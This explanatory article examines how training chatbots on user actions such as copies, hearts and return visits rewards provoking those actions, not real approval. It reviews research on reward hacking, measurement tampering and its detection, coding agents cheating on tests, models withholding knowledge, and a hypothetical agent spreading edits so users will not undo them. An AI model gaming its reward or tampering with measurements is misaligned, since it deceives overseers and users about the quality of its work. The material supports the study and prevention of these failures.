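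Suppose the average item scores 2 for a user. A video with an enticing title scores 2.2 on all its features and 0.9 on its title, and a video with a dull title scores 3 and 0.6. Before the subtraction, the first video ranks higher, because 2.2 × 0.9 = 1.98 and 3 × 0.6 = 1.80. Subtracting 2 × 0.9 and 2 × 0.6 leaves 0.18 and 0.60, so the second video then ranks higher.

Wang and colleagues trained the recommender only on clicks but tested whether it gave high ranks to items that users went on to like, as judged by the signs of satisfaction described earlier. The table shows NDCG for the top ten recommendations, a standard ranking score that is higher when liked items appear nearer the top.

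| Method | TikTok videos | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on clicks | 0.0333 | 0.0817 |
| Ignoring titles | 0.0339 | 0.0780 |
| Inverse propensity weighting | 0.0314 | 0.0663 |
| Training only on clicks that led to likes | 0.0294 | 0.0799 |
| Reordering the results by each item's share of likes | 0.0367 | 0.0831 |
| Subtracting the title's direct effect | 0.0370 | 0.0878 |

The subtraction method beat ordinary training by 11.1% on videos and 7.5% on news, while inverse propensity weighting did worse than ordinary training on both. Ignoring titles lowered the score for news, presumably because titles also tell people what an article is about. For videos, reordering by likes did almost as well as the subtraction, so a modest amount of feedback given after the click can be very useful.

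Most of the improvement came from learning the two scores together. In a comparison of the top 20 recommendations, a version with the new graph but no subtraction achieved about two-thirds of the improvement for videos and 85% for news. Even with the subtraction, a catchier title still raises the final score of an item that scores above average on all its features.

In another test, the researchers took items that users had liked and replaced each title with one from an item that few people liked after clicking. The new method moved these mismatched items further down the ranking than ordinary training did. But all of these tests used existing titles and past clicks. They didn't deploy the recommender and then let publishers, or a trained policy, write new titles to suit it.

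The method depends on a clear division between what people see before they act and what they see afterwards. Notifications and links have this division, but a user who copies a chatbot's answer has usually read all of it first. The developer could try treating the formatting as the title and the words as the content. But numbered steps can make an answer clearer as well as easier to copy, so subtracting their effect would penalise some real improvements. Words can also raise the propensity without improving the answer. For example, a closing line such as "send this to your manager today" is part of the content, so the method wouldn't subtract its effect.

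### Measuring the propensity after each update

A developer could survey users again after every update. For policy B, a survey would find 54% approval, which implies the correct propensity of 0.30. But the survey would already answer the main question, so the propensity would be useful only for extending that answer to responses that nobody rated.

The developer would also need about 1,060 ratings for each policy, from randomly chosen users, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in approval from 60% to 54%. Cursor updates its coding agent about every five hours, so it would need nearly five such surveys a day. Re-estimating the propensity from the new log alone would require no survey, but that log fits 81% approval and a propensity of 0.20 just as well as it fits the true values.

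*Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) describes a trade-off between deploying each new model immediately, which keeps changing the data, and waiting to collect more data about a model that may be out of date. Small updates, each followed by a survey, would keep the reported approval close to the truth. But if the correction uses one average propensity, the incentive to raise the propensity would remain. An update that raises it by 5% still earns a 5% higher reward until the next survey resets the estimate. After eight or nine such updates, the propensity would have risen from 0.20 to 0.30, even though every report was nearly accurate.

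To remove the incentive, the developer has to use the new ratings to estimate the propensity of each kind of answer. Boxed answers would then lose their unfair advantage in the next round of training. The policy could still learn ways of presenting answers that the last survey didn't cover, so this works best if surveys are run more often than new ones appear.

### Randomised exposure

A developer can solve some of these problems more directly by randomly choosing which users see the same content with a box and which see it without. This supplies the overlap that Hager and colleagues found necessary. As with the copy button, the developer would still need a survey to learn about approval. Hager and colleagues recommend collecting randomised data where possible, but note that randomisation can make the product worse for the users it affects.

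Randomisation can also reveal changes in users' habits. The developer could keep a random group of users on the old policy and, after some months, show both groups the same set of answers. If users of the new policy copy more of these answers but don't approve of more, the new policy has changed their propensity to copy. The developer must assign each user to a single policy, because randomising each message separately would expose everyone to the new policy, and any new habit would affect the results for both policies.

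*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows, for a related problem, that some experiments can't distinguish between two explanations. The paper models a user who repeatedly chooses between options and an observer who sees only the choices. Suppose an option succeeds 50% of the time, but the user overlooks a fifth of the successes. That user behaves exactly like one who perceives accurately but whose option succeeds 40% of the time, so no amount of observation can distinguish them. Making the option fail several times in a row doesn't help, because both users see only failures.

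The same experiment does reveal confirmation bias, in which users discount failures that contradict a strong belief. A biased user keeps choosing the option after an unbiased user would have given up on it. An experiment therefore helps only if the competing explanations predict different reactions to it. Even then, deliberately making things fail is a heavy burden to put on users so that a developer can learn about them.

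### Why ImplicitRM's test doesn't settle the question

Wang and colleagues made chatbots safer by training them with ImplicitRM, but they did not test whether the correction survives a change of policy. The simulated users copied responses only while the researchers were creating the reward model's training data. The researchers then froze the reward model, and no user, real or simulated, reacted to anything the new chatbots wrote, so the propensity could not change.

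The simulated feedback also left out the effect of packaging. Random errors in the reward model could still have misled the training, but the policies had little time to exploit them in 20 updates. The good results show that the method can handle many missing copies when training is brief.

The final scores measured safety, not user approval. DeepSeek-V3.2, the language model that judged the responses, counted refusing a harmful request as a success. A user who made that request would probably neither approve of the refusal nor copy it.

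## Can provoked actions be detected as measurement tampering?

Developers can't separate approval from the propensity to act using a log of copies alone, but they usually log several kinds of action, and a policy that provokes one kind may leave the others unchanged. A similar problem is *measurement tampering*, in which an AI system makes several measurements show a good outcome that did not occur. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces four datasets for testing whether a detector can catch it. One of the paper's examples of an imperfect measurement is the time users spend on a website, which developers use as a proxy for satisfaction.

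### Diamonds, real and fake

Each example in the datasets consists of a text, several yes-or-no measurements and a true answer that the detector doesn't get during training. The measurements always match the true answer in the *trusted set*, which contains simple cases that people understand, but may not in the *untrusted set*. When all the measurements of an untrusted example are positive, the detector has to tell whether it is a *real positive*, where the good outcome occurred, or a *fake positive*, where it didn't.

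In the diamond-in-a-vault dataset, each text is a short Python program. A list called the vault initially contains a diamond, and a "protector" and a "robber" each run some code. Three measurements then check whether the vault holds something as shiny as a diamond, whether it holds something as hard as one, and whether its printed contents include the word "Diamond".

| Example | What the code does | Shine | Hardness | Name | Diamond there? |
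|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real positive | The protector adds shiny glass, and the robber takes the glass | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Negative | The robber takes the diamond | No | No | No | No |
| Mixed | The protector adds a rock as hard as a diamond, and the robber takes the diamond | No | Yes | No | No |
| Fake positive | As in the mixed case, but the protector also rewrites the code that reports shine and contents | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

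Of the 20,000 untrusted programs used for training, 40% are real positives, 10% are fake positives, 35% are negative on every measurement and 15% are mixed.

The other three datasets have the same structure:

- In *generated stories*, the question is whether an AI in a story really earns its profit target, and the measurements are what an auditor would find on the bank's website, by phone and in the transaction records.
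- In *text properties*, the question is whether a text meets a condition that makes an editor add joy, predictions and a film reference, and the measurements check for those additions, which other conditions can imitate.
- In *function correctness*, the question is whether a program does what its description asks, and the measurements are test results.

### Learning from botched tampering

The main techniques start with a language model trained to predict the measurements from the text. To predict three readings of a vault, the model probably has to track whether the diamond is there, so its activations may contain that information. Roger and colleagues look for it with a *probe*, a simple classifier that takes those activations as input.

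Their most successful technique, *probing for evidence of tampering*, relies on the mixed cases. If the vault passes the hardness check but fails the other two, something has interfered. The probe learns to distinguish mixed cases from trusted ones, without seeing any untrusted examples in which all the measurements are positive. It then scores those untrusted examples, in the hope that successful tampering and failed tampering look alike inside the model.

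The *dirtiness probe* instead learns to distinguish trusted positives from untrusted ones, on the theory that fake positives will look stranger than real ones. *Probing after concept erasure* removes from the activations the information about whether all the measurements are positive, then trains a probe on the trusted set. *Exclusion fine-tuning* retrains the whole model to predict whether all the measurements are positive, but leaves out untrusted examples with all-positive measurements to make the model less likely to associate signs of tampering with a positive result.

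Each technique's score is the probability that it rates a random real positive above a random fake one, so random guessing would score 0.5. On the diamond dataset, probing for evidence of tampering reached 0.93, the dirtiness probe 0.91 and exclusion fine-tuning 0.89.

Roger and colleagues trained a probe on the true answers to serve as a performance ceiling. They describe the diamond dataset results inconsistently, reporting four techniques close to the ceiling in a summary table but none in another passage. On the stories dataset, the ceiling was almost perfect and no technique came near it, though probing for evidence of tampering did best. On the text properties dataset, that technique also beat simple fine-tuning but fell well short of the ceiling. On the function correctness dataset, no technique beat simple fine-tuning.

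A likely reason is that mixed measurements in the last two datasets often occur without tampering. A faulty program can pass some tests and fail others, so a mixed result is weak evidence of tampering. Roger and colleagues don't know whether the techniques failed because of real weaknesses or because the datasets are unrealistic. They also used fixed examples, so no policy was learning to evade the detector.

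### Detection since 2023

Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, repeated the test on two of the datasets. Probing for evidence of tampering scored 0.985 on the diamonds and 0.961 on the stories; they list the original scores as 0.95 and 0.86. They suspect the difference comes from chance variation in training the measurement predictor and warn against comparing the two sets of results directly.

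Their own method, ACE, trains two classifiers that must both fit the trusted set, then pushes them to disagree confidently on the untrusted examples where they already disagree most. Ideally, one classifier tracks the measurements and the other tracks the diamond. ACE came within 0.01 of the probe on the diamonds but did less well on the stories. Because it never uses the untrusted measurements, it could also work against a system that leaves no botched attempts behind.

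A detector that works on one model may not work on another. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) tested detectors that look for unusual internal activity in models trained to answer differently in certain contexts. On arithmetic, the detectors averaged between 0.86 and 0.93 for both a Mistral and a Meta model. On a task about populations, they averaged 0.91 for the Mistral model and 0.49 for the Meta model. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes a model that withholds what it knows about vulnerabilities in code, and none of the methods tested for eliciting that knowledge worked well.

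Other recent detectors are language models that read a transcript and judge whether it contains reward hacking. In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) combined eleven datasets of such transcripts and tested six models on about 5,000 examples. The best scored 0.962. Four of the models were 98 to 100% accurate at spotting changes to the code that computes the reward, but their overall accuracy was 11 to 16 percentage points lower on two collections of long tool-use tasks than on the other sources.

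In *BAITBENCH* (2026), agents could take planted shortcuts in machine learning tasks. Judges, who also saw which files each agent had read and written, classified between 21% and 76% of runs as reward hacking, depending on the agent. This kind of evidence is in the agent's own files, but detecting that a chatbot provoked a user into copying text would require knowing what the user thought of the answer.

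### Copies and return visits as measurements

For a chatbot, the measurements could be whether a user copies an answer, shares it, returns within a week and writes a friendly next message. The trusted set could be answers from before the policy was trained on user actions, or answers that the developer had asked users about directly.

Old answers are a poor trusted set because the measurements didn't match the truth even then. Suppose a satisfied user copies an answer 20% of the time, shares it 2% of the time, returns 50% of the time and writes something friendly 10% of the time. If these actions are independent, only one good answer in 5,000 gets all four. In the vault, though, all three measurements are almost always positive when the diamond is there. So the developer has to compare how often groups of users act, rather than look for single answers that pass every check.

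The earlier example shows how this could work. Policy A gives better answers, and policy B packages its answers for copying. Suppose 50% of users who approve of an answer return within a week, compared with 30% of those who don't.

| Policy | Approval | Copy rate | Return rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 60% | 12.0% | 42.0% |
| A: better answers | 66% | 13.2% | 43.2% |
| B: answers packaged for copying | 54% | 16.2% | 40.8% |

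Under policy A, the rates of copying and return visits both rise. Under policy B, copies rise by a third while return visits fall slightly, so the case is mixed. Meta's chatbot had a similarly mixed result, with hearts rising by 28% while its helpfulness score fell.

About 1,100 users per policy would give the developer an 80% chance of detecting the rise in copies under policy B. The same chance of detecting the fall in return visits would take about 26,000 users per policy, because return visits depend only weakly on approval in this example. With fewer users, return visits would probably appear unchanged under both policies.

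The developer also has to compare the levels of the two measurements, not just check that they are still correlated. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) found that, in most of the settings where it calculated the correlation, trained agents could do worse on the true goal while measured and true reward remained positively correlated. A correlation found before training is even less reassuring. In an example from *Correlated Proxies* (2024), higher average speed goes with shorter commutes when people drive normally, but a policy trained to maximise average speed produces worse commutes than ordinary human driving.

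### Disagreement without provocation

User actions often disagree for innocent reasons, which makes them more like test results than readings of a vault. Someone who gets a good answer to a tax question may copy it and not return until the next tax year, while someone who enjoys a long chat may return every day and never copy anything. A probe trained on users who copied but didn't return might just learn to recognise tax questions.

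Assigning users to the two policies at random helps because both then start with the same mix of tax questions and chats. The developer could also create known cases of provocation. Roger and colleagues suggest that people could write examples of partial tampering when a policy produces too few. For a chatbot, the developer could show random groups of users the same answer with or without the line "send this to your manager today". Any extra shares must come from the added line, and the developer could train a detector on those answers.

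Such a detector would mainly catch the kinds of provocation the developer had thought of. Language model judges have the same limitation. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), the judge's instructions describe how the evaluator works and list ways of manipulating it. A developer could add copy boxes, farewells and teasers to such a list. But a copy box is often the best way to present a command, so the judge would also have to identify when one is out of place.

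Such decisions are difficult for judges even in code. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave coding agents problems on which they could cheat and compared several judges with human reviewers. On 145 clear problems, the GPT-5 judge raised one false alarm and missed no cheating that the reviewers knew of. On nine problems with faulty or ambiguous tests, its answers differed from the reviewers' four times, though Gabor and colleagues thought most of its answers were defensible.

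### The log is accurate

Unlike a fake positive in the vault, where the code reports a shine that nothing there has, a provoked copy involves no false reading. The user really did copy the text, so no check of the logging system will find an error.

*Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (2026) makes this distinction for unusual data in general. A *measurement anomaly* is a wrong record, such as a reading from a broken sensor. A *mechanistic anomaly* is a correct record of a process that has changed. A copy box changes the process that leads from approval to copying, so the extra copies are mechanistic anomalies. Cursor's broken tool calls were closer to tampering because they kept failed attempts out of the training data.

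Roger and colleagues' definition also excludes most provoked actions. They reserve "measurement tampering" for cases where the measurements are so robust that all of them failing together "requires some 'intention'", and a policy can learn to use copy boxes without any intention. This also affects detection, because their probes are meant to extract information that the model has and the overseer lacks, namely that the readings are false. A model that predicts copying may have learned only that boxes get copied, in which case its activations contain no hidden fact about approval for a probe to find.

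A reader who reviewed the accompanying forum post, *benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, doubts that anyone can build robust and redundant measurements for most important tasks, but still considers the problem a useful test of detection methods. User actions support this doubt, since none of them was a robust measure of approval even before training.

### When every measurement rises

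A developer could infer approval from several actions if approval were the only reason those actions were correlated. Three yes-or-no actions have eight possible combinations. Their frequencies add up to one, so the log gives seven independent numbers. There are also seven unknowns: the approval rate, and the rate of each action among users who approve and among users who don't. The developer could usually solve for all seven, given that approving users act more often. This would remove the ambiguity of a log that records only copies.

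The calculation requires the actions to be independent of one another among users with the same opinion. Roger and colleagues note that many methods for combining several views of the same thing assume this, and that their own datasets violate it. Chatbot users' actions would violate it too, since some people copy, share and return often because they use the chatbot all day. The calculation could then separate heavy users from light ones and label the heavy users as satisfied.

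A policy can create such a connection itself. Suppose policy B also adopts a warmer tone, as Meta's chatbot did, and this makes every user six percentage points more likely to return, whatever they think of the answers. The return rate rises to 46.8%, above policy A's. Shares and friendly messages may well rise too, since people tend to be friendly in return. All the measurements are now consistent with an improved chatbot, but approval is still 54%.

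Adding measurements doesn't help if they share the same flaw. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that averaging reward models reduces reward hacking when their errors are independent and cancel out on average. If the models are biased towards the same flawed preferences, the average keeps that bias. A measurement left out of the reward can fail in the same way. Gabor and colleagues hid some tests from the coding agents, but three incomplete solutions by Claude Code passed the hidden tests too, because these covered the problem no better than the visible ones. Return visits could be just as uninformative about a warm chatbot trained only on copies.

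### Where is the diamond?

Roger and colleagues could score their detectors and calculate a performance ceiling because anyone can run a vault program and check the list for a diamond. Approval exists only in the user's judgement, so a developer can't score a detector of provoked actions without asking users. That judgement can also change, for example when a user discovers a week later that an answer they copied was wrong.

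The stories dataset gets around a similar problem by treating GPT-4's answer as the truth about whether the AI earned its profit. A developer could likewise use a language model to rate each chatbot answer, but the score would then measure how well the detector matches that model's ratings, and real users might disagree with both the detector and the model.

A random survey would measure approval without a detector, so it is more practical to use the logged actions to decide where to survey more users. A sudden rise in copies without a rise in return visits would be a good reason to survey the users of a new policy. Some surveys would still have to be random, because the warm version of policy B would never produce this pattern.

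## Which reward designs weaken the incentive?

Training on copies favours policy B, which packages its answers for copying, over policy A, which gives better answers. The table shows how other rewards would score the two policies in the earlier example, where the starting policy had 60% approval and a 20% propensity to act.

| Reward | Policy A | Policy B | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|---|
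| Copies | 13.2% | 16.2% | A log |
| Survey answers | 66% | 54% | Judgements from randomly chosen users |
| Return visits within a week | 43.2% | 40.8% | A week's wait and many users |
| Copies, if approval is at least 60% | 13.2% | Rejected | An independent model of quality |
| Copies at the starting policy's propensity | 13.2% | 10.8% | A separate measure of approval |

All four alternatives favour A, but each needs something that a log of copies doesn't contain.

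A simpler adjustment, correcting for how much engagement each person usually gets, doesn't remove the incentive to provoke. In *RLNVR*, Krishnan and Evans (2025) trained a model to write social media posts using engagement on the network Bluesky. From each post's engagement, they subtracted the author's average over about five recent posts, so popular accounts had no advantage. But two posts by the same author can still differ in how strongly they provoke replies, and Krishnan and Evans acknowledge that high engagement can reflect controversy or manipulation.

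### Asking users whether or not they acted

A developer can remove the propensity to copy from the reward by asking users chosen at random, regardless of what they did, whether an answer was good. In the simple copy model, everyone who copies an answer approves of it, so a survey of only copiers would find 100% approval under every policy.

Detecting policy B's fall in approval from 60% to 54% takes a fairly small survey. With n answers for each policy, the standard error of the difference, which is the typical size of the chance variation in it, is

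√(0.60 × 0.40 / n + 0.54 × 0.46 / n) = √(0.488 / n)

Han and colleagues use the same formula for hearts. A measured difference is usually considered significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For a test to find significance 80% of the time, the true difference must be about 2.8 standard errors. Setting 0.06 equal to 2.8 × √(0.488 / n) gives about 1,060 answers per policy. With half as many answers, the test would detect the six-point fall only about half the time. Detecting a three-point fall 80% of the time would take about 4,200 answers per policy.

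The developer has to ask 10,600 people per policy if one user in ten answers, and 53,000 if one in fifty does. Even the larger number is only about 5% of the million prompts that each version of Meta's chatbot received. Training a reward model on survey answers would take many more answers. Meta trained its model of hearts on a million examples, and collecting that many answers at a 10% response rate would mean interrupting users ten million times.

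Non-response is harder to fix than a small sample because answering a survey is also a user action. For example, satisfied users may be more likely to answer than dissatisfied ones.

| Policy | True approval | Satisfied users who answer | Dissatisfied users who answer | Approval in the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 60% | 10% | 5% | 75% |
| B, same response rates | 54% | 10% | 5% | 70% |
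| B, satisfied users answer more often | 54% | 13% | 5% | 75% |

If response rates stay constant, the survey overstates approval but still shows that it fell. If B's friendlier tone also makes satisfied users more likely to answer, the survey no longer shows the fall, even with more answers. A policy trained on these answers could learn to encourage satisfied users to respond.

A high response rate limits the error that missing responses can cause. If 90% of the people asked respond and 60% of those who respond approve, approval among everyone asked must be between 54% and 64%. At a 10% response rate, it could be between 6% and 96%. To raise the response rate, a developer could pay a random group of users in advance to rate any reply on request, although people who know they are in a study may use the chatbot differently.

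### Waiting for a later outcome

A developer can also reward something that happens after users have had time to judge the output. GitHub originally tuned Copilot, its coding assistant, to maximise its acceptance rate, the share of suggestions that programmers accept. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that this can favour many short, simple suggestions. The company therefore began to optimise for accepted and retained characters as well, the suggested text that stays in the code.

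Suppose programmers accept 40% of ten-character suggestions and keep all of the text. They accept only 25% of 80-character suggestions and later delete 30% of the text they accepted. Short suggestions score higher on acceptance rate, but long ones leave an average of 14 characters in the code per suggestion shown, compared with 4 for short ones.

GitHub reports that its newer model has 20% more accepted and retained characters and a 12% higher acceptance rate, but the model also responds with 35% less delay. Programmers can use a suggestion only if it appears before they type the line themselves, so the shorter delay could explain part of both gains even if the suggested code is no better.

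Rewarding retained characters favors longer suggestions. An early version of the model, trained with reinforcement learning, wrote overly long completions with too many comments, so GitHub added a penalty for unnecessary comments. GitHub doesn't say which part of the reward caused the problem, but a reward for retained characters would have encouraged it, because programmers have little reason to delete a harmless comment. If they kept comments as often as code, adding 40 characters of comments to each long suggestion would raise the average from 14 retained characters to 21.

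Cursor's measure of whether an edit persists in the codebase can be gamed in a different way. A user has to do something to record a copy, but an edit persists unless the user removes it, so e for persistence is already close to 1 and has little room to rise. A policy could instead raise e0, because programmers may leave an edit they dislike if undoing it is too much work.

Suppose programmers approve of 60% of edits, and keep 95% of those and 40% of the rest, so that 73% of all edits persist. Raising approval to 66% increases persistence to 76.3%, but getting programmers to keep 50% of the edits they don't approve of increases it to 77%. An agent could do this by spreading each change across so many files that removing it becomes tedious. Cursor hasn't reported this behaviour. A developer could check for it by asking programmers whether they approve of a random sample of the edits they kept.

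Waiting also slows training. Cursor can release a new version of its agent every five hours, so a reward based on whether code survives for a week would measure a version about 34 updates old. Jackson and colleagues say that training on an older version's data is harder and more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. Most of their feedback currently arrives within an hour. They expect longer tasks to produce less frequent but clearer feedback, because users will judge a finished result instead of a single edit.

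### Setting a minimum standard of quality

Meta trained its chatbot on hearts, helpfulness and safety as separate tasks with different weights, so gains in hearts on one set of prompts could make up for lower helpfulness on another. The same trade-off can arise within a single reply if the developer adds the scores together. In the copying example, suppose the reward is approval, as estimated by a quality model, plus w times the copy rate. Policy B scores 0.12 lower than A on approval and 0.03 higher on copy rate, so B wins when w is above 4. If the developer instead rejects anything below 60% approval, B loses however many copies it gets.

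Han and colleagues suggest such a constraint for future work, optimising for hearts only among replies with a high helpfulness score. They expect the helpfulness model to give a high score to a goodbye when the user is leaving, but not to repeated farewells. This would be easy to try because their training method generates four replies to each prompt and learns from the one with the highest score, so it could first discard replies that aren't helpful enough. The helpfulness model would also have to score replies to the prompts used for hearts, which it did not do in their experiment.

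A constraint stops approval from falling below the minimum but gives the policy no reason to exceed it. A policy with 60% approval and a 30% propensity would have a copy rate of 18% and beat policy A. The developer can raise the minimum, but then fewer replies qualify and the policy has less to learn from. If the quality model wrongly accepts poor replies that users often react to, training will favour those replies too.

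Aperstein, Halifa and colleagues (2026) use a penalty instead of a strict limit in *LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait*. They argue that clickbait exaggerates techniques that are legitimate in moderation, such as revealing only part of a story to create interest. As a language model writes a headline one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, one guide model raises the probability of engaging continuations and another lowers the probability of those that resemble clickbait.

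The penalty is mild. The system subtracts the clickbait score, a probability between 0 and 1, from each token's log-probability with a coefficient of 1. Even if the guide gives a continuation the maximum score of 1, the penalty reduces its relative weight only to 37% (e⁻¹) of the original. A strong enough preference for engagement can outweigh that.

The clickbait guide scored above 0.99, where 0.5 is chance, but the test was easy. The guide had to distinguish Reuters headlines from exaggerated versions that GPT-4o-mini had written, and its training data came from the same process. Real clickbait, or a new style that a policy discovered, could be much harder to recognise.

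The paper gives a few example headlines and leaves human ratings and real clicks to future work. Some of the examples are unconvincing. With the penalty, a report that Lockheed Martin had won a $450 million Pentagon contract became "Lockheed Martin Lands Lucrative Pentagon Deal: But at What Cost to Taxpayers?" This version omits the amount and hints at a scandal that the original headline doesn't mention. The version without the penalty at least kept the figure.

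### Ignoring one route to the reward

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose removing the incentive to influence *delicate* parts of the world, which are hard to specify a reward for and easy to manipulate. A user's political views are one example. The developer chooses which part to protect and a default action. Training then scores each possible action by the reward it would earn if the delicate part had developed as it would under the default action.

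In their first example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns 1 point and a short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and takes the short path. Farquhar and colleagues instead calculate the reward as if the person were still on the path, so the agent gains nothing by pushing and takes the long path. If the person ends up in the river by accident, the agent will use the short path, because it still responds to where the person is even though it has no incentive to move them.

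For copying, the delicate part could be the user's readiness to copy. If it is fixed at the starting policy's 20%, policy A's reward is 0.66 × 0.20 = 0.132 and policy B's is 0.54 × 0.20 = 0.108. This calculation doesn't require knowing how readily the user copies under B, but it does require B's approval, which isn't in the log. A developer who knew B's approval could reward it directly.

The method is more useful when the propensity depends on something visible. If a copy button were the only reason users made extra copies of B's answers, the developer could train a model to predict copying, using answers with and without the button, and then score every answer as if it had none. The reward would still favor other ways of provoking copies, such as ready-made messages, unless the developer identified those too.

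Farquhar and colleagues tested their method in Krueger and colleagues' simulated news service, treating users' interests as the delicate part. They estimated how those interests would develop by default in three ways: simulating a random recommender, assuming a fixed rule for how interests grow, and leaving interests at their starting values. All three slowed the drift in users' interests, and simulating a random recommender worked slightly better than the others. Accuracy was similar to that of ordinary training, and training took less than 15% longer.

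Interests still drifted even when recommendations were random, because the simulation has some drift built in. Removing an incentive therefore protects users only if the system is unlikely to harm them by accident. Carroll and colleagues similarly object that a recommender with no incentive to change preferences can still push them in an undesirable direction. They prefer to predict the change and penalise it.

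The method also requires a causal diagram and some way to observe the delicate part, which is difficult for beliefs or moods. When effects unfold over several steps, as habits do, the developer can't determine from experiments alone how much of the reward came through the forbidden route. Farquhar and colleagues can calculate this in a simulation because they wrote its rules.

### When outsiders write the content

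A platform that displays items from outside vendors can still face clickbait after changing its own algorithm, because the vendors choose the titles and pictures. *Bandits Meet Mechanism Design to Combat Clickbait in Online Recommendation* (Kleine Buening, Saha and colleagues, 2023) models this as a bandit problem in which each vendor sets the click rate of its own item. The item's value to a user who clicks is fixed. Vendors want as many clicks as possible, while the platform wants clicks that give users value.

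In their main example, an item with click rate s and value μ after the click is worth

sμ − 5(s − μ)²

to the platform. The second term penalises descriptions that attract far more or far fewer clicks than the item deserves. For an item with a value of 0.8, the best click rate is 0.88, which is worth 0.672 to the platform. If the vendor exaggerates until everyone clicks, the item is worth only 0.600.

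The problem remains even if the platform knows every item's true value. If the platform always displays the most valuable item, its vendor will raise the click rate to 100%, since the item appears anyway. If the platform instead displays the item with the highest score on the formula, the best vendor can exaggerate until its advantage over the runner-up disappears.

Their algorithm, UCB-S, instead threatens vendors with exclusion. To allow for uncertainty, it chooses items by an optimistic estimate of their value after a click. It also tracks a range of plausible values for each item's click rate and post-click value, and permanently removes an item when the two ranges become inconsistent with the click rate the platform wants. A vendor that keeps to that rate has almost no chance of being removed. The best vendors would lose the most from exclusion, and their items are shown most often,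 which makes any exaggeration easier to detect.

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that the platform's average loss per display shrinks towards zero over time, provided that no vendor could gain by changing its click rate alone. They also simulated four vendors that adjusted their click rates over 20 periods of 50,000 displays each. With a standard algorithm, all four stayed close to a 100% click rate. With UCB-S, the best vendor moved close to the desired rate, while weaker vendors exaggerated more. UCB-S did worse at first because it removed every dishonest vendor and then chose among them at random.

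The vendors in this model can't change their descriptions partway through a period, and the platform must observe value after each click and know which click rate suits which value. Knowing the right rate is a serious obstacle for copying, because it might be 40% for good factual answers and below 2% for equally good conversation, and a developer who knew those rates would already know the propensities.

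### Promising not to optimise for engagement

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI said it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether users accomplished what they came for. It said it also paid attention to whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT was useful. Two months later, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, an internal memo set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5%. The memo doesn't prove that OpenAI broke its word, because a company can pursue that goal without training on return visits, for example by adding features.

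OpenAI also publishes a *Model Spec*, which describes how its models should behave. OpenAI says in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that the "No other objectives" section commits it to optimising responses for user benefit, not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". This wording leaves OpenAI to judge which extra use is non-beneficial. The company reorganised the Model Spec around five values in October 2026, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found it similar to the previous version in philosophy and practice.

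Outsiders can test how the models behave, for example by counting teasers or unnecessary farewells, and OpenAI has released a set of scenarios for comparing the models' behaviour with its Model Spec. But they can't tell from the replies whether clicks or return visits were part of the reward, and OpenAI describes its commitment on this point as going beyond directly measurable behaviour. To check it, they would need to see the training rewards and the criteria for choosing which model to release.

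Ignoring user actions altogether also carries a risk, because substitutes can misjudge what real users want. Han and colleagues argue this about annotators, and Jackson and colleagues argue it about simulated users. GitHub found that checking whether code runs didn't always predict what programmers preferred.

These are reasons to have users judge the answers in a survey, which doesn't reward the policy for provoking actions. But logs can reveal rare failures that a survey would miss. A problem that affects one reply in 10,000 would probably not appear among 1,060 survey answers, but would occur about 100 times in a million logged replies. User actions also introduce errors. Meta's hearts model sometimes penalised appropriate refusals, and filtering the training data barely helped.

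Han and colleagues also propose using predicted hearts to block releases that users would like less, alongside checks of helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety. If extra hearts earn no credit, this puts much less pressure on a model to provoke them than training on predicted hearts does. But the rule could prevent a developer from undoing earlier provocation. For example, replacing policy B with policy A would raise approval from 54% to 66% but reduce copies by 19%, so a rule against falling copy rates would block the better policy. When user actions fall, it is therefore better to survey users than to block the release automatically.
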